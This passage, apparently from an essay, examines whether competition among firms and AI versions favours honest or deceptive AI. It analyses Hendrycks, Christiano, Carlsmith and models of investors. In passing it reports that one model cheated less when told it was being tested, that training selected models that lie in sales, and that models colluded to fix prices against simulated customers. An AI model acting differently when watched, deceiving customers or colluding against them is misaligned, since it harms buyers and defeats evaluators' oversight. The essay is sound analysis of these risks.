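Selection among firms slows down if there are few of them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist to avoid the costs of doing everything through the market, and his theory predicts that they grow larger as running them internally gets cheaper. Patel expects AI to reduce coordination costs so much that firms will become much larger than today's. If one became a monopoly, it could stay honest indefinitely without being driven out by competitors, but no honest rival would challenge it if it were dishonest.

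Patel also expects the managers of an AI-run company to know almost everything about it while its shareholders learn no more than they do now. This would weaken the threat of a takeover, because a buyer who does not know how much profit the company loses by being honest cannot estimate how much it would gain by ending that honesty.

Even if some giants fail, their failure reveals little about any one practice. Branwen points out that bankruptcy is a single yes-or-no outcome that reflects millions of decisions. The effect of each policy would show up in averages across thousands of small firms, but among five giants it would be indistinguishable from the effects of their other differences.

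Selection also needs variety. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* uses Price's equation to show that exact copies would hardly evolve, because selection works only on differences that affect how fast things reproduce. If firms with 95% of the market rent an AI that refuses to mislead customers even when told to, and the other firms grow two percentage points a year faster, those other firms gain about 0.1 percentage points of market share a year. If each group held half the market, the faster-growing firms would gain half a point. But when so many firms share a model, its developer can change the conduct of nearly the whole industry with one update.

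Shared models could also expose honest firms to competition they now escape. In the earlier example of three rules, honest firms gained market share for more than 90 years at the expense of badly run ones. If the badly run firms could rent a first-rate AI manager and become as profitable as the most profitable firms, the honest firms would lose share from the first year.

### Honesty that customers can check

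AI could make honesty profitable if it let customers verify which firms are honest. Millidge suggests that AI systems could monitor each other far better than people can by reading one another's code and internal states, and that they would remember past conduct for longer.

This would help the one honest company among ten in the example based on Baland and Ferroni's model. Customers would pay $10 more for contracts from an honest industry, but that company could raise its price by only $1. If honesty costs it $8 per customer, it loses $7 on each. If customers can verify how it behaves, it can charge the full $10 more and gain $2 on each. It then grows faster than its dishonest competitors, so competition favors honest companies.

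Reading the instructions given to a company's AI would not be enough for customers to verify its honesty, because instructions did not keep El and Zou's models truthful. A scheduled inspection could make the AI look more honest than it is, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt mentioned a test. An auditor would get better evidence by sampling records of ordinary sales.

Verification does not help when customers do not care about what is being verified, as with the shoemaker who refuses to hire children. It can even do harm when firms compete on quantity, because rivals expand to serve the customers that an honest company turns away.

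### Does the least restrained AI win in the end?

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will favor selfish AI. Natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because they differ from each other, developers base new versions on old ones, and people use some versions more than others. An AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so the second does better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable.

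Blume and Easley's theorem supports this for firms that share a technology and have equally patient owners, but it gives the direction of selection, not its speed. Hendrycks expects AI to evolve fast because it could pass through many generations in minutes. The speed depends on what counts as a generation. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population. That many generations would take about 11,000 years if new firms replace 7% of an industry each year, but about 15 years if a company releases a new version of its AI every week. So selection among versions of an AI could be much faster than selection among the firms that use it, although a company would still have to wait for customers to react before it could learn whether a version drives them away.

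Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks overlooks the difference between blind selection and breeding. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, these systems resemble domesticated animals. Breeders have produced gentle, obedient dogs by not breeding from aggressive ones. They add that domesticated animals can still be dangerous, since some breeders want fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would be dangerous.

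In business, the breeder is whoever chooses the AI, and the outcome depends on what that person can observe. An owner who listens to sales calls can discard a version that lies, but one who looks only at revenue will keep the version that sells most, as El and Zou's training did, and so may select for deception without meaning to. The reply to Hendrycks is therefore strong only for faults that owners or customers notice.

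### Copying the winning strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers the assumption that whatever strategy an AI with bad aims might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use a matching strategy and gain about as much. Under this assumption, people with good aims need not lose. For instance, an owner who wants to help the poor could run a company exactly as a greedy owner would and give the money away at the end.

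The models of investors support this. Blume and Easley's survival index depends on an investor's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on what they ultimately want to buy. But Christiano's argument covers only aims that can wait until the competition is over. An owner who refuses to mislead customers has to follow that rule in every sale, and so cannot copy a strategy that consists of misleading them.

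Christiano accepts that people who care less than others about the distant future will have less influence on it, but thinks this may give their rivals only a one-time advantage. That is true if these people spend half of their wealth today and then invest like everyone else, since they will always have half the influence they could have had. If they instead spend two percentage points more of their wealth than others every year, the advantage keeps growing. They lose half of their relative wealth in 35 years and three quarters in 70.

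In the discussion of the essay, Wei Dai objects that people cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replies that their AI would do the copying, guided by an even more capable AI's judgment of which resources are useful. This requires an honest AI to be about as skilled as its rivals. GPT-6 Astra earned the most in Vending-Bench without lying, which suggests this is possible.

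The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 talk that people often confuse two problems with competition. Sometimes competition leaves all the competitors worse off, as in an arms race, so they all have a reason to agree to stop. In other cases, good values are a handicap, and the winners don't want to stop. Carlsmith says such handicaps could include moral rules against lying and stealing.

The broadband market can have both problems at different times. While only one company misleads its customers, it profits from this and will oppose a law against it. Once every company does it and free entry has pushed returns back to 6%, none of them still gains from it, and they might all accept the law. An honest company may have to survive until that later period to benefit from it.

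Carlsmith worries most about agents that want only to grow, and compares them to locusts. In the investor models, such an agent spends nothing. If an owner earns the same return but spends 3% of their wealth a year, their wealth relative to the locust's halves about every 23 years. Honest owners can also spend nothing, but if they earn 4% and the locust earns 6%, their relative wealth still halves every 35 years. An agreement cannot solve this, because the locust already has what it wants. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require limits on this kind of competition, and warns that an authority strong enough to impose them could itself do great harm.

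Millidge is more hopeful and argues that competition produces cooperation, because groups that work together beat individuals who fight. In this account, kindness and fairness evolved among people because they were useful. These traits depend on conditions such as roughly equal power, repeated dealings, memory of past conduct and a way to punish cheats. AI might strengthen some of these conditions through better memory and monitoring, but weaken others if a few systems become far more powerful than the rest.

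The vending business that loses money by refusing refunds to regular customers illustrates how treating customers well can be profitable. But firms can also cooperate with each other against their customers. The models that fixed prices in the Vending-Bench Arena met most of Millidge's conditions for cooperation, since they had similar power, dealt with each other repeatedly and could punish a rival that broke the agreement, while their simulated customers could do none of this. Hendrycks similarly objects that people will have little to offer in return once AI is far more capable than they are. Customers can offer money as long as companies need it, but this protects them only if they can find out how a company has treated others and buy from someone else.
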